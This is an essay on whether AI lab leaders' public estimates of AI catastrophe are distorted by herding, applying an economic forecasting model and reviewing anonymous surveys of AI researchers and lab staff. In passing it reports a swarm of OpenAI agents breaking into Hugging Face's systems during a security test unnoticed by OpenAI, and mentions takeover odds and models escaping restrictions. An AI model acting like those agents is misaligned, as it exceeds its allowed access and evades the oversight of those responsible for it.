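# Ways of asking AI lab leaders for catastrophe estimates that weaken herding

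## What AI lab leaders have said about catastrophe, and what herding means

A catastrophe estimate, or "p(doom)" in industry slang, is a stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. A complete estimate also defines the event and sets a time limit. The estimates that attract the most attention come from lab leaders, meaning the chief executives, chief scientists and heads of safety at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These leaders see unreleased models and internal test results, so outsiders want to know what they have concluded. But they speak in front of investors, regulators, staff and competitors, and each knows roughly what the others have said. Economists call it herding when forecasters stay close to other people's forecasts for reasons like these.

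The estimates became headline news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model), announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In a follow-up post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear. Within 90 minutes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it pursue the goals that people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10%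 within the next decade". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, some readers took this figure for a blunder and others for marketing.

Hubinger's post specifies an event, a time period and a number, though the number is only a lower bound. Few statements by AI company heads include all three.

### The leaders' own statements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his best-known figure on 17 September 2025, at a Washington summit held by the news site Axios. His interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered a somewhat different question, giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", with no time limit. These figures add up to 100% and leave no room for a middling future, so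 the 25% presumably covers much besides extinction. His January 2026 essay had a similarly broad subject, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as "civilization-level damage".

Elon Musk, who heads xAI, has given nearly the same numbers for several different outcomes. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, without giving a time period. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Musk answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", in five to ten years, as Damian Reilly reported in the *Spectator*. Cruz recalled the exchange in September 2026, and the old figure returned to headlines such as TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Later that month, Musk told China Media Group that a good outcome was about 90% likely and a bad one 10%,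 according to a secondhand Russian account, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин*. He may have grown more hopeful since 2024, or he may have rounded. When an interviewer asked him, also in September, whether everyone would be dead in ten years, he joked that we will all die some day anyway. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* includes no number from him.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declines to give an estimate. On 30 July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He called the odds "very low" but would not offer even a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Three days after Coxon's post, he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new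 interview*, 2026). He added that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", the companies had to act so as to take none of those risks (Prothom Alo, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI had not taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity and would not (Mint, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*). This comes close to an upper bound, because whatever Altman believes, he wants listeners to put the risk below 10%, at least for OpenAI's own conduct.

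Other leaders have spoken about the danger without giving a figure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has compared AI with climate change as a global challenge and said that it could be "terribly destructive". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". At a summit in Paris the same year, he said that the biggest risk could be missing out. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called worry about existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told his company not to talk to the media without approval. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected most of these remarks in a survey of company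 statements up to November 2025. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put extinction from AI among the world's priority risks, without giving a probability.

The newest figure from inside a company comes from Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. He is close to the lab's leaders, though not quite one himself. At the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI prevents people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. He also gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover if developers build as fast and as carelessly as they can. That month, Amodei, Altman and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, argued in public about how much control people should hand to AI systems. Tahiti Infos'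 *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) covered the exchange but reported no probabilities.

### Why the figures do not compare

Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so it cannot be more likely than things going really badly. Amodei's 25% is therefore consistent with any probability of extinction from nearly zero to 25%. If he thinks people would survive most of the bad futures, he and Altman may have similar views on extinction, even though one sounds alarmed and the other calm.

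Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% mislead in the opposite way, by making the two men seem to agree. In the Cruz interview, Musk was talking about annihilation within ten years at most. Anyone who puts the chance of that at 10 to 20% must put the chance of things going badly in any way, at any time, at least as high, and probably a good deal higher. Taken literally, Musk's words make him the more pessimistic of the two, even though his number is lower. But I doubt either man meant his words so exactly, since both were answering aloud on a stage or in a studio.

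The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event it describes. If the yearly risk of extinction were constant, which is surely wrong but keeps the arithmetic simple, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a risk of about 1% a year (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). At that rate, the chance of extinction between September 2026 and the end of 2029 would be about 3.5%. A 10% chance by the end of 2029 would require a yearly risk of about 3%, three times as high.

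Press accounts have blurred these differences. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade". As Business Standard's *No IPO in 2026, firm to prioritise safety* (2026) printed it, the risk that Altman called "unacceptable" in his Fortune interview was a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) opened with a coin toss "over the next year or so", but Christiano had given that timeframe for his 20% estimate, and his coin flip was conditional. Shontell attributed estimates of 10 to 20% to Musk and 10 to 25% to Amodei without specifying the outcome or the deadline.

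A reader who sees enough of these lists will conclude that informed people put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25%. That range is the consensus in the sense relevant to herding, which is the estimate that respondents and their audience already consider usual, whether or not anyone worked it out carefully.

### Herding, and other reasons for sounding alike

A leader herds when he reports an estimate closer to the consensus than his own belief, or when he ignores his private signal (information or conclusions his audience lacks) because of what others have said. If the consensus is 15%, a chief executive who believes 40% and says 20% is herding, and so is one who believes 1% and says 10%. One who believes 15% and says 15% is not. The opposite of herding is exaggeration, as when someone who believes 20% says 50%. Coxon described executives who think the danger is worse than they say.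 Leaders who privately think the danger is slight but speak gravely in public would also be herding, though employees are less likely to resign over that.

Similar statements from lab leaders have at least four possible causes, which are hard to tell apart. For example, on 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The same day, Altman posted that he agreed, and Musk also spoke of the need to slow down.

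Reputational herding happens when people move their estimates towards those of others because they worry about how an unusual estimate would make them look. Once Amodei had spoken, a rival who disagreed four days after Coxon's resignation would have seemed reckless, while agreeing in principle carried little risk. Leaders do think about how talk of risk sounds. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" and against "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". A speaker can follow this advice about tone without changing any number, but someone with a high estimate who fears sounding like a zealot has a reason to understate it. Economists have modelled this effect.

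In an information cascade, each person follows earlier speakers because those speakers seem to know something. Suppose the head of one company has seen reassuring test results and would have said 3%. He hears two rivals say 20%, assumes they have seen something he has not, and says 15%. A fourth leader hears three high estimates and raises his own, though the third added almost no new information. Each leader honestly reports what he believes, but the audience never learns of the third leader's test results. Altman might have been following Amodei in this way on 12 September. But he wrote that the subject had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, and if so, he had reasons of his own before he read the essay.

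The influence motive is the wish to sway policy, investors or rivals with the estimate one reports. The Los Angeles Times mentions cynics who think the biggest companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would hinder new competitors. On that view, the three men called for a slowdown because their companies are already ahead. The same motive can push an estimate down, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that Hubinger's post might complicate Anthropic's sale. The post does not seem to have deterred investors, as The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) put the shares 17% above the offer price when trading began on 19 November. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, insisted that the fear was real and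 not marketing, and said he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, but outsiders cannot check such a declaration. Companies that want the same law will sound alike even if none of them cares about the consensus, and the influence motive may produce either herding or exaggeration, depending on which way a speaker wants to push.

Lab leaders may give similar estimates because they have seen the same evidence, which is not herding. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Altman said of that time that "we're in a different league now", according to Mint. Musk cited the same attack when he argued that sufficiently advanced models could escape their restrictions. People who grow more worried after studying the same incident will converge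 even if they ignore each other's views. A way of asking that drove their answers apart would make the answers worse, so a wider spread of estimates does not prove that a method has weakened herding.

Herding among the lab leaders is therefore suspected but has not been shown. Showing it would require comparing their private beliefs with their public statements. Coxon's post comes closest, but it is the testimony of one researcher, who was leaving in protest and described executives as a group. The colleagues who backed him that week mostly confirmed a different part of his story, about what researchers think rather than how chief executives talk. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that his view was common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Amodei, a better-placed witness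 than Coxon, made a stronger charge on 13 September, when he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, as quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). But companies can lie without copying one another, so his remark does not show whether anyone's estimate moved towards the consensus.

### Five ways of asking

Five survey designs might reveal more of what the leaders think. Nobody appears to have used any of them to survey the leaders, so most of the evidence comes from other forecasters, such as economists and central bankers.

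- In an anonymous survey not even the organiser can link an answer to a person, and in a confidential survey the organiser knows who answered what but promises not to reveal it.
- Sealed estimates are ones that all respondents fix before any of them sees another's, so that nobody can follow an earlier speaker.
- Forecasts scored against outcomes use a formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and since nobody can collect a score after extinction, they rely on related questions that resolve within a few years.
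- Money stakes, in a prediction market or a personal bet, make it expensive to state a probability that one does not believe.
- Confidential filings would have every company answer the same defined questions for a regulator, out of sight of the public and of its rivals.

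## How concern for reputation changes a reported probability

Economists have modelled reputational herding in enough detail to calculate how far a forecaster would shift a number. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), a chapter for the *Handbook of Economic Forecasting*, presents a model that combines two opposing motives. Forecasters who want to look well informed stay near the consensus, while those who want to be the only one who got it right move away from it. The three economists had in mind people who forecast growth and company profits, not lab leaders.

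### The model

All forecasters have the same public information about a quantity x, such as next year's economic growth. The estimate based on that information is m, the consensus, which has precision v. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high v means that public information leaves little uncertainty about x.) Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals x plus a random error and has precision t. They all publish their forecasts simultaneously. Later x becomes known, and an audience judges how good each forecaster's information was.

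In equilibrium, when forecasters and audience correctly anticipate each other's behaviour, every report f is a weighted average of the consensus and the private signal:

f = (1 − a)m + as

Honest forecasters report their best estimate of x, which means setting a = t/(t + v). If the private signal is as precise as the public information, their report falls halfway between the two. Forecasters herd when they set a below the honest value and exaggerate when they set it above.

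A forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to report a number closer to the consensus than her best estimate. Her audience is trying to judge her private information, so it infers from her report the signal she received and compares that signal with what happened. Her signal lies further from the consensus than her best estimate does, and she knows that the extra distance is probably error. If she reported honestly, the audience could infer the more distant signal. She would look better informed if the audience thought her signal had matched her best estimate, and she can create that impression by moving her report toward the consensus.

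If audiences learn to expect this, someone who cares only about reputation can no longer convey a precise number, because nobody would believe it. She can credibly reveal only whether her signal was above or below the consensus. Altman's "very low" and Pichai's "actually pretty high" are roughly this kind of statement, although people also speak vaguely when they have no number in mind. Marinovic and colleagues repeat a story from *The Economist* about a sample of London garbage men who presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect and were surprisingly good at forecasting economic variables.

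Competition has the opposite effect. Suppose a prize goes to whoever comes closest to the outcome, and joint winners share it. A forecaster who moves slightly from her best estimate towards her private signal barely lowers her chance of winning, but she would share the prize with fewer people because fewer forecasts lie that far from the consensus. The prize can be fame. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose method did not work especially well but who advertised his successes heavily. A lab leader who gave an unusual warning and turned out to be right might expect similar attention, provided people survived the catastrophe.

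To combine the two motives, the model multiplies a reputation payoff, raised to the power δ, by a contest payoff, raised to the power 1 − δ. The strength of reputational concern is then θ = δ/(1 − δ). At θ = 0 forecasters care only about the contest, and θ grows without limit as reputation crowds the contest out. (A later passage of the chapter labels the two extreme cases in a way that does not fit this definition.) The weight on the private signal is

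a(θ) = [√(t(4v + t) − 8θv²/(t + v)) − t] / (2v)

Since θ appears only in the subtracted term under the square root, a falls as θ rises. Forecasts are honest only when θ = tv/(2(t + v)), where the two motives cancel. As θ approaches t(t + v)/(2v), a falls to zero, and beyond that point forecasters can convey only rough categories.

Both distortions depend on a consensus. Without any public information, a forecaster would do best in either case by reporting honestly. A lab leader who gave a figure before there was a usual answer had no consensus to adjust it towards.

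### An example in log-odds

The model uses normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so it can't be applied directly to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. It can be applied to their log-odds, which have no limits. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is about −2.2. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as long as the step from 33% to 50%.

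In this example, the consensus is 10% and a lab leader's private evidence (his signal), considered alone, points to 50%. The two are equally precise (t = v = 1), which for the consensus means a two-thirds chance that the right figure is between about 4% and 23%. His honest report is halfway between them in log-odds, which is 25% (odds of 1 to 3). But if his audience trusts him to be honest, they will infer from a report of 25% that his signal was 50%, which he himself thinks is too high. To make them believe that his signal was 25%, he would have to report about 16%.

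Once the audience anticipates the shading, the formula applies. With these precisions, it reduces to a = (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2. The last column of the table shows the reports of a second leader, whose reassuring private evidence points to 1%.

| Motive | θ | a | Report if the signal is 50% | Report if the signal is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition only | 0 | 0.62 | 30% | 2.5% |
| The two motives cancel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% | 3% |
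| Strong concern for reputation | 0.75 | 0.21 | 15% | 6% |
| Reputation at the limit | just under 1 | about 0 | 10% | 10% |

Reputation can have a large effect even when it carries less weight than the contest. When θ is 0.75, the weights are about 43% on reputation and 57% on the contest, and the leader who believes the probability is 25% reports 15%. The leader with reassuring evidence herds upwards, believing 3% but reporting 6%.

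An audience that knew θ could undo the shading and recover the honest estimate, but nobody knows θ for any lab leader. In this example, a report of 15% might come from a leader who believes 25% and worries about his reputation, an honest one who believes 15%, or a pure competitor who believes 14%. A way of asking that gave every leader the same known incentives would therefore help even if it did not make them honest. For the same reason, exaggeration does less harm than extreme herding, because an audience can correct an inflated number but cannot recover a signal that the speaker has left out.

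The percentages are only an illustration. The model assumes that people eventually observe x, but nobody ever observes the right probability of a catastrophe. The contest formula also assumes a very large number of forecasters, and there are few lab leaders. Forecasters also don't always herd in practice. When Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to published forecasts of American growth, they found exaggeration instead.

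### When nobody can observe the outcome

Marinovic and colleagues remark in passing that if the outcome never became known, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always report the consensus, to hide the noise in their own information. The prospect of a later check reduces herding but does not eliminate it. Extinction forecasts have no such check. Harford notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, to define the event, set a deadline and wait, is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Taken literally, Marinovic and colleagues' remark implies that leaders who care only about reputation would just repeat the consensus when asked for catastrophe estimates.

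If life is normal in November 2027, everyone will know that the disaster to which Christiano gave a 20% probability did not happen, but they will learn little about his judgement. Someone who said 20% gave normal life an 80% chance, and someone who said 1% gave it 99%, so that outcome favours the second forecaster by only 1.24 to 1.

A high estimate of extinction risk may later look foolish, but a low one never will, because extinction would leave no one to assign blame. A leader who anticipates this has a reason to give an estimate below the consensus, not just to repeat it.

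Smaller events provide a further check. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn something about the larger ones. Similarly, a leader who had dismissed the idea of AI agents coordinating an attack would have lost some credibility after the Hugging Face incident.

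The model's forecasters also do not know how precise their own signals are, and the remark about unobserved outcomes depends on this. Marinovic and colleagues contrast it with Prendergast and Stole (1996), in which managers know their own precision and the audience judges them without ever seeing the outcome. These managers exaggerate because an extreme position suggests precise information. Lab leaders resemble them, since a chief executive knows whether he has just read alarming test results. Without an observed outcome to check his estimate, he could therefore overstate his disagreement with the consensus.

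If forecasts can still be partly checked against outcomes, forecasters who know how precise their own information is shift their estimates towards a loose consensus and away from a firm one. Published estimates of AI catastrophe vary so much that the consensus is probably loose, which favours herding. Studies cited in the chapter also support this, because they found that stock analysts herd more when the horizon is long and the environment uncertain. Still, the case for expecting lab leaders to herd is weaker than one would conclude based on the remark about unobserved outcomes.

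### Forecasters who gain from a biased number

In the basic model, forecasters do not care whether the audience thinks x is high or low. Marinovic and colleagues extend it to forecasters who do care, such as politicians who want voters to expect a strong economy, or stock analysts whose employers win business from the companies the analysts praise. They represent this influence motive with a term β, added to the reputation payoff, that is positive for forecasters who gain from overstating x and negative for those who gain from understating it. Each report then shifts in the direction that benefits the forecaster. The shift grows with β, and also with θ because the benefit depends on what the audience infers from the report.

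Something similar may happen among economists. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert report that when a Republican is president, Republican forecasters predict growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters do (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, 2025). But this could be sincere optimism.

For lab leaders, β could be positive or negative, because hope for favourable regulation and an upcoming share sale push it in opposite directions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also mentions the suspicion that companies call for a slower pace because they want to spend less on the race.

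Reputational shading lowers the reports of people with alarming evidence and raises the reports of people with reassuring evidence, so its average effect is zero. A shared β does shift the average, so if every company wants the same law, averaging their estimates does not remove the bias.

Even a leader with nothing to gain might bias a warning. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) consider forecasts that change the outcome by leading policymakers to act. If forecasters are unsure how the policymaker will react, a systematically biased forecast can be best even if they only want to minimise squared error. Marinovic and colleagues assume that forecasts don't affect the outcome, but people who warn about AI usually hope theirs will. If a government responds to an estimate of 25% by cutting the risk to 5%, the lower risk does not prove the warning wrong.

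### What each way of asking could change

Anonymous and confidential surveys remove the pressure to herd and the pressure to exaggerate if nobody who matters to a leader can connect him with his answer, because the answer then can't affect his reputation or win him fame. He then has no reason to misreport, but also little reason to think carefully about his answer, and Marinovic and colleagues concede that their theory does not predict what forecasters do in this situation. The influence motive remains if the organiser publishes an average, because each leader can still move it.

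The effect of a confidential survey also depends on who can still see the answers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that a high p(doom) seems to have become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment. Investors presumably prefer a low one. A leader may therefore face a different consensus in each group, and a confidential survey run by safety researchers would remove only the pressure from investors.

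Sealed estimates prevent information cascades and the copying that occurs in models where forecasters speak in turn, but they do not prevent reputational shading. The forecasters in this model already report simultaneously, and they can still herd because they all know the consensus beforehand. Lab leaders have been hearing one another's figures for years, so they would still know those figures when giving sealed estimates.

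Once a question resolves, lab leaders' forecasts can be scored against the outcome. If the reward is a prize for the best forecaster, the leaders would exaggerate to win it. A proper scoring rule avoids this because it rewards each person's own accuracy, whatever the others say. Money stakes also tie the payoff to the outcome, so biased forecasts lose money on average.

In a confidential filing, a leader gives his estimate to a regulator instead of the public. He would worry less about how it looked to investors and rivals, but he might gain more from biasing it, because the regulator can impose rules on his company.

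Even honest answers can produce an average that is too close to the consensus, and none of these designs corrects that. Suppose that five leaders, with the precisions used above, each have independent evidence pointing to 50%. Each honestly reports 25%, so the average is also 25%. But each report includes the 10% consensus, so the average gives it too much weight. Someone who pooled all five signals and counted the consensus once would arrive at 41%. The gap would be smaller for real lab leaders, who share much of their evidence.

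### Whether lab leaders know anything special

This matters only if lab leaders have private signals worth learning. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone does. In a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events or a reliable theory, and that extinction from AI has neither, which leaves only guesses. They looked at a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The participants, they wrote, "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

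That sentence was about tournament forecasters, not lab leaders. But in September 2026, after p(doom) had become a subject of public debate, AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and added that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

In the model, their view corresponds to a t near zero. With t = 0.01 and v = 1, a private signal of 50% raises the honest report from 10% to just 10.2%, so the public loses almost no information when a leader repeats the consensus. He is also very likely to repeat it, because a θ of only 0.005 is enough to remove his signal from the report. An honest forecaster with a very weak signal would say much the same as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023. According to Harford, Hinton recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable"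 but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

If forecasters had no private information and shared a consensus, though, honest ones would all give the same number, and the tournament participants did not. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people held before they joined the field. The model cannot account for this because it assumes that everyone starts from the same public view. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and the same is true of lab leaders, a survey that eliminated herding would produce more varied answers but reveal little except the leaders' temperaments.

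Honest estimates can still be inaccurate. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people treat AI leaders' warnings as either true or insincere, and rarely consider that the leaders might be sincere but wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute that many executives have a high p(doom).

Lab leaders do, however, have information that the tournament participants lacked. They see models that the public never will. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* recounts that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Its executives presumably know in detail what the tests found. Leaders can also learn of incidents inside their companies that outsiders never hear about, and they know the size and timing of the next training runs. But their knowledge has gaps. Singal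 points out that OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it.

How useful this information is depends on the question. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think people can usefully forecast milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects. A chief executive who knows his company's training plans may have a precise signal about what its models will be able to do next year. His signal about whether such models would kill everyone is bound to be weaker, although tests of whether a model stays within its instructions have some bearing on it. His t is therefore probably well above zero for the next few years of AI development and much lower for extinction, so herding on the nearer questions would hide more from the public.

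## Anonymous and confidential surveys of a very small group

Leaving a leader's name off his answer is the simplest way to free him from concern for his reputation, but it works only as long as nobody can link the answer to him. The press and rival companies can try to identify him from whatever the organiser publishes. The organiser may already know who gave each answer, and a court can order the organiser to hand over any records that exist.

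An anonymous survey keeps no record linking an answer to a person, so the organiser has no such record to disclose and a court has none to demand. But the organiser must make sure that each leader answers only once and that nobody else answers, without learning whose answer is whose. One method is to seal single-use access codes in identical envelopes and let each leader draw one. The time of a reply or the wording of a comment could still identify someone. The organiser also could not tell whether a chief executive filled in the form personally or passed it to the press office.

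The organiser of a confidential survey can ask a leader what he meant by "catastrophe" or why he has changed his mind since last year. But the leader has to trust the organiser's discretion, computer security and ability to resist a court. Boston College promised former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups that it would keep their recorded interviews secret until they died. In 2011 the US Justice Department, acting for the police in Northern Ireland, subpoenaed recordings, and federal courts made the college hand some over. A lab leader might fear that his answers would be subpoenaed after a serious accident, when shareholders or victims would want to know whether he had privately expected it.

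Respondents in a pseudonymous survey keep the same code from one round to the next. The American Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes economists' individual forecasts under such codes. How well the codes protect people depends on who holds the list matching codes to names. If a law firm holds it, the organiser cannot leak it, but a court can still order the firm to hand it over. Destroying the list prevents this, but a series of answers can still identify a person. If one code's estimate jumps from 5% to 20% in the month that one chief executive starts warning the public, readers will conclude that the code belongs to that executive.

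Anonymity and confidentiality don't stop an information cascade. A leader who has sincerely raised his estimate because his rivals sound worried will write the higher number on an anonymous form too. The organiser could ask him both for his overall estimate and for the estimate he would give if he had only his own company's evidence. People probably answer the second question badly, but a large gap between the answers would at least show that much of his estimate came from others.

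### Surveys of AI researchers

There is no survey of the lab leaders to draw on, so the nearest evidence comes from people in the same field or, at best, the same companies. The best-known series of surveys is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that publishes the answers without names. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The 2024 round took place in December 2024, and the results appeared only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. Respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a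 mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%.

The question has hardly changed since 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the earlier wording, which set no deadline and asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, so the median doubled in a year while the mean rose by only two points.

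The spread of answers is better evidence about herding than the average is. AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the 2024 question, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% while 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the quartiles at 1%, 10% and 25%. If respondents had all been hiding behind a consensus of 10%, their answers would not have varied this much. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which fits the spread. But the answers would look much the same whether respondents were unafraid to give unusual estimates or had nothing to base an estimate on.

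The wording of a question changes the answers even when the promise of privacy stays the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The effect was larger for questions about timing. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. An organiser comparing named with unnamed answers would therefore have to keep the wording identical, or the difference could come from the question.

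How a survey defines catastrophe matters just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, counted more than a million deaths or a loss above 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030, but these answers aren't comparable to estimates of extinction.

The AI Impacts figures don't carry over very far to lab leaders, since the leading companies have been publishing less at the venues from which the organisers drew their addresses, and the sample therefore probably contains too few of their researchers. Two observations hint that leaders would give higher numbers. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually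 Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* quotes him. Portfolio also mentions that the median expert on a separate survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. But Marks was giving one employee's impression, and a person can expect rapid progress without expecting a disaster, as Altman says he does.

### Lab staff with and without their names

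A few surveys have polled people closer to the labs. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI. Forty-four replied. In one, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%. Respondents could leave their employer blank. Those who named OpenAI averaged about 21%, and those who named Bensinger's institute averaged 80%. Bensinger published the individual answers in a spreadsheet without names.

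These numbers were higher than most of the estimates that individuals in the same circles had given in public, as one would expect if people lower their estimates when their names are attached. Another survey from about the same time, which also didn't name its respondents, weakens that explanation. It had 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations and covered a broader category of AI catastrophe, which should have raised the answers, yet its median was 10% and its mean 23%. It included far fewer people from Bensinger's institute. Its form also offered a list of probabilities to choose from, fourteen of them below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents unsure what a normal answer looked like could have taken a hint from that list, so the design of a questionnaire can push people toward similar answers even when they can't see each other's.

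Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, got a better response in 2023, when 51 of the 92 experts they invited from AI companies, universities and civil society took part. They asked whether the companies should adopt certain safety practices, such as assessing risks before release, but did not ask for the probability of a catastrophe. Their survey suggests that some lab staff will answer safety questions from an outside organiser, but it provides little evidence of how those staff would respond to a request for a number.

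In September 2026, lab employees began giving high estimates under their own names. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. All of these are at or above the median that AI Impacts got from respondents whose names it withheld. The same month, lab workers who spoke to the BBC and did not want to be named mocked the warnings of extinction.

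Anonymity may lower the numbers in some companies. Where worried colleagues set the tone, an employee who thinks the danger is slight may prefer to say so without his name, just as the leader with reassuring evidence in the reputation model shades his estimate upwards. But the people who spoke had chosen to speak, and that choice probably explains more of the difference. Irving and Nanda appeared in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, which had recorded 22 and released 12. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and concedes that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. Selection can have a very large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a close variant of the AI Impacts question to their audience beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

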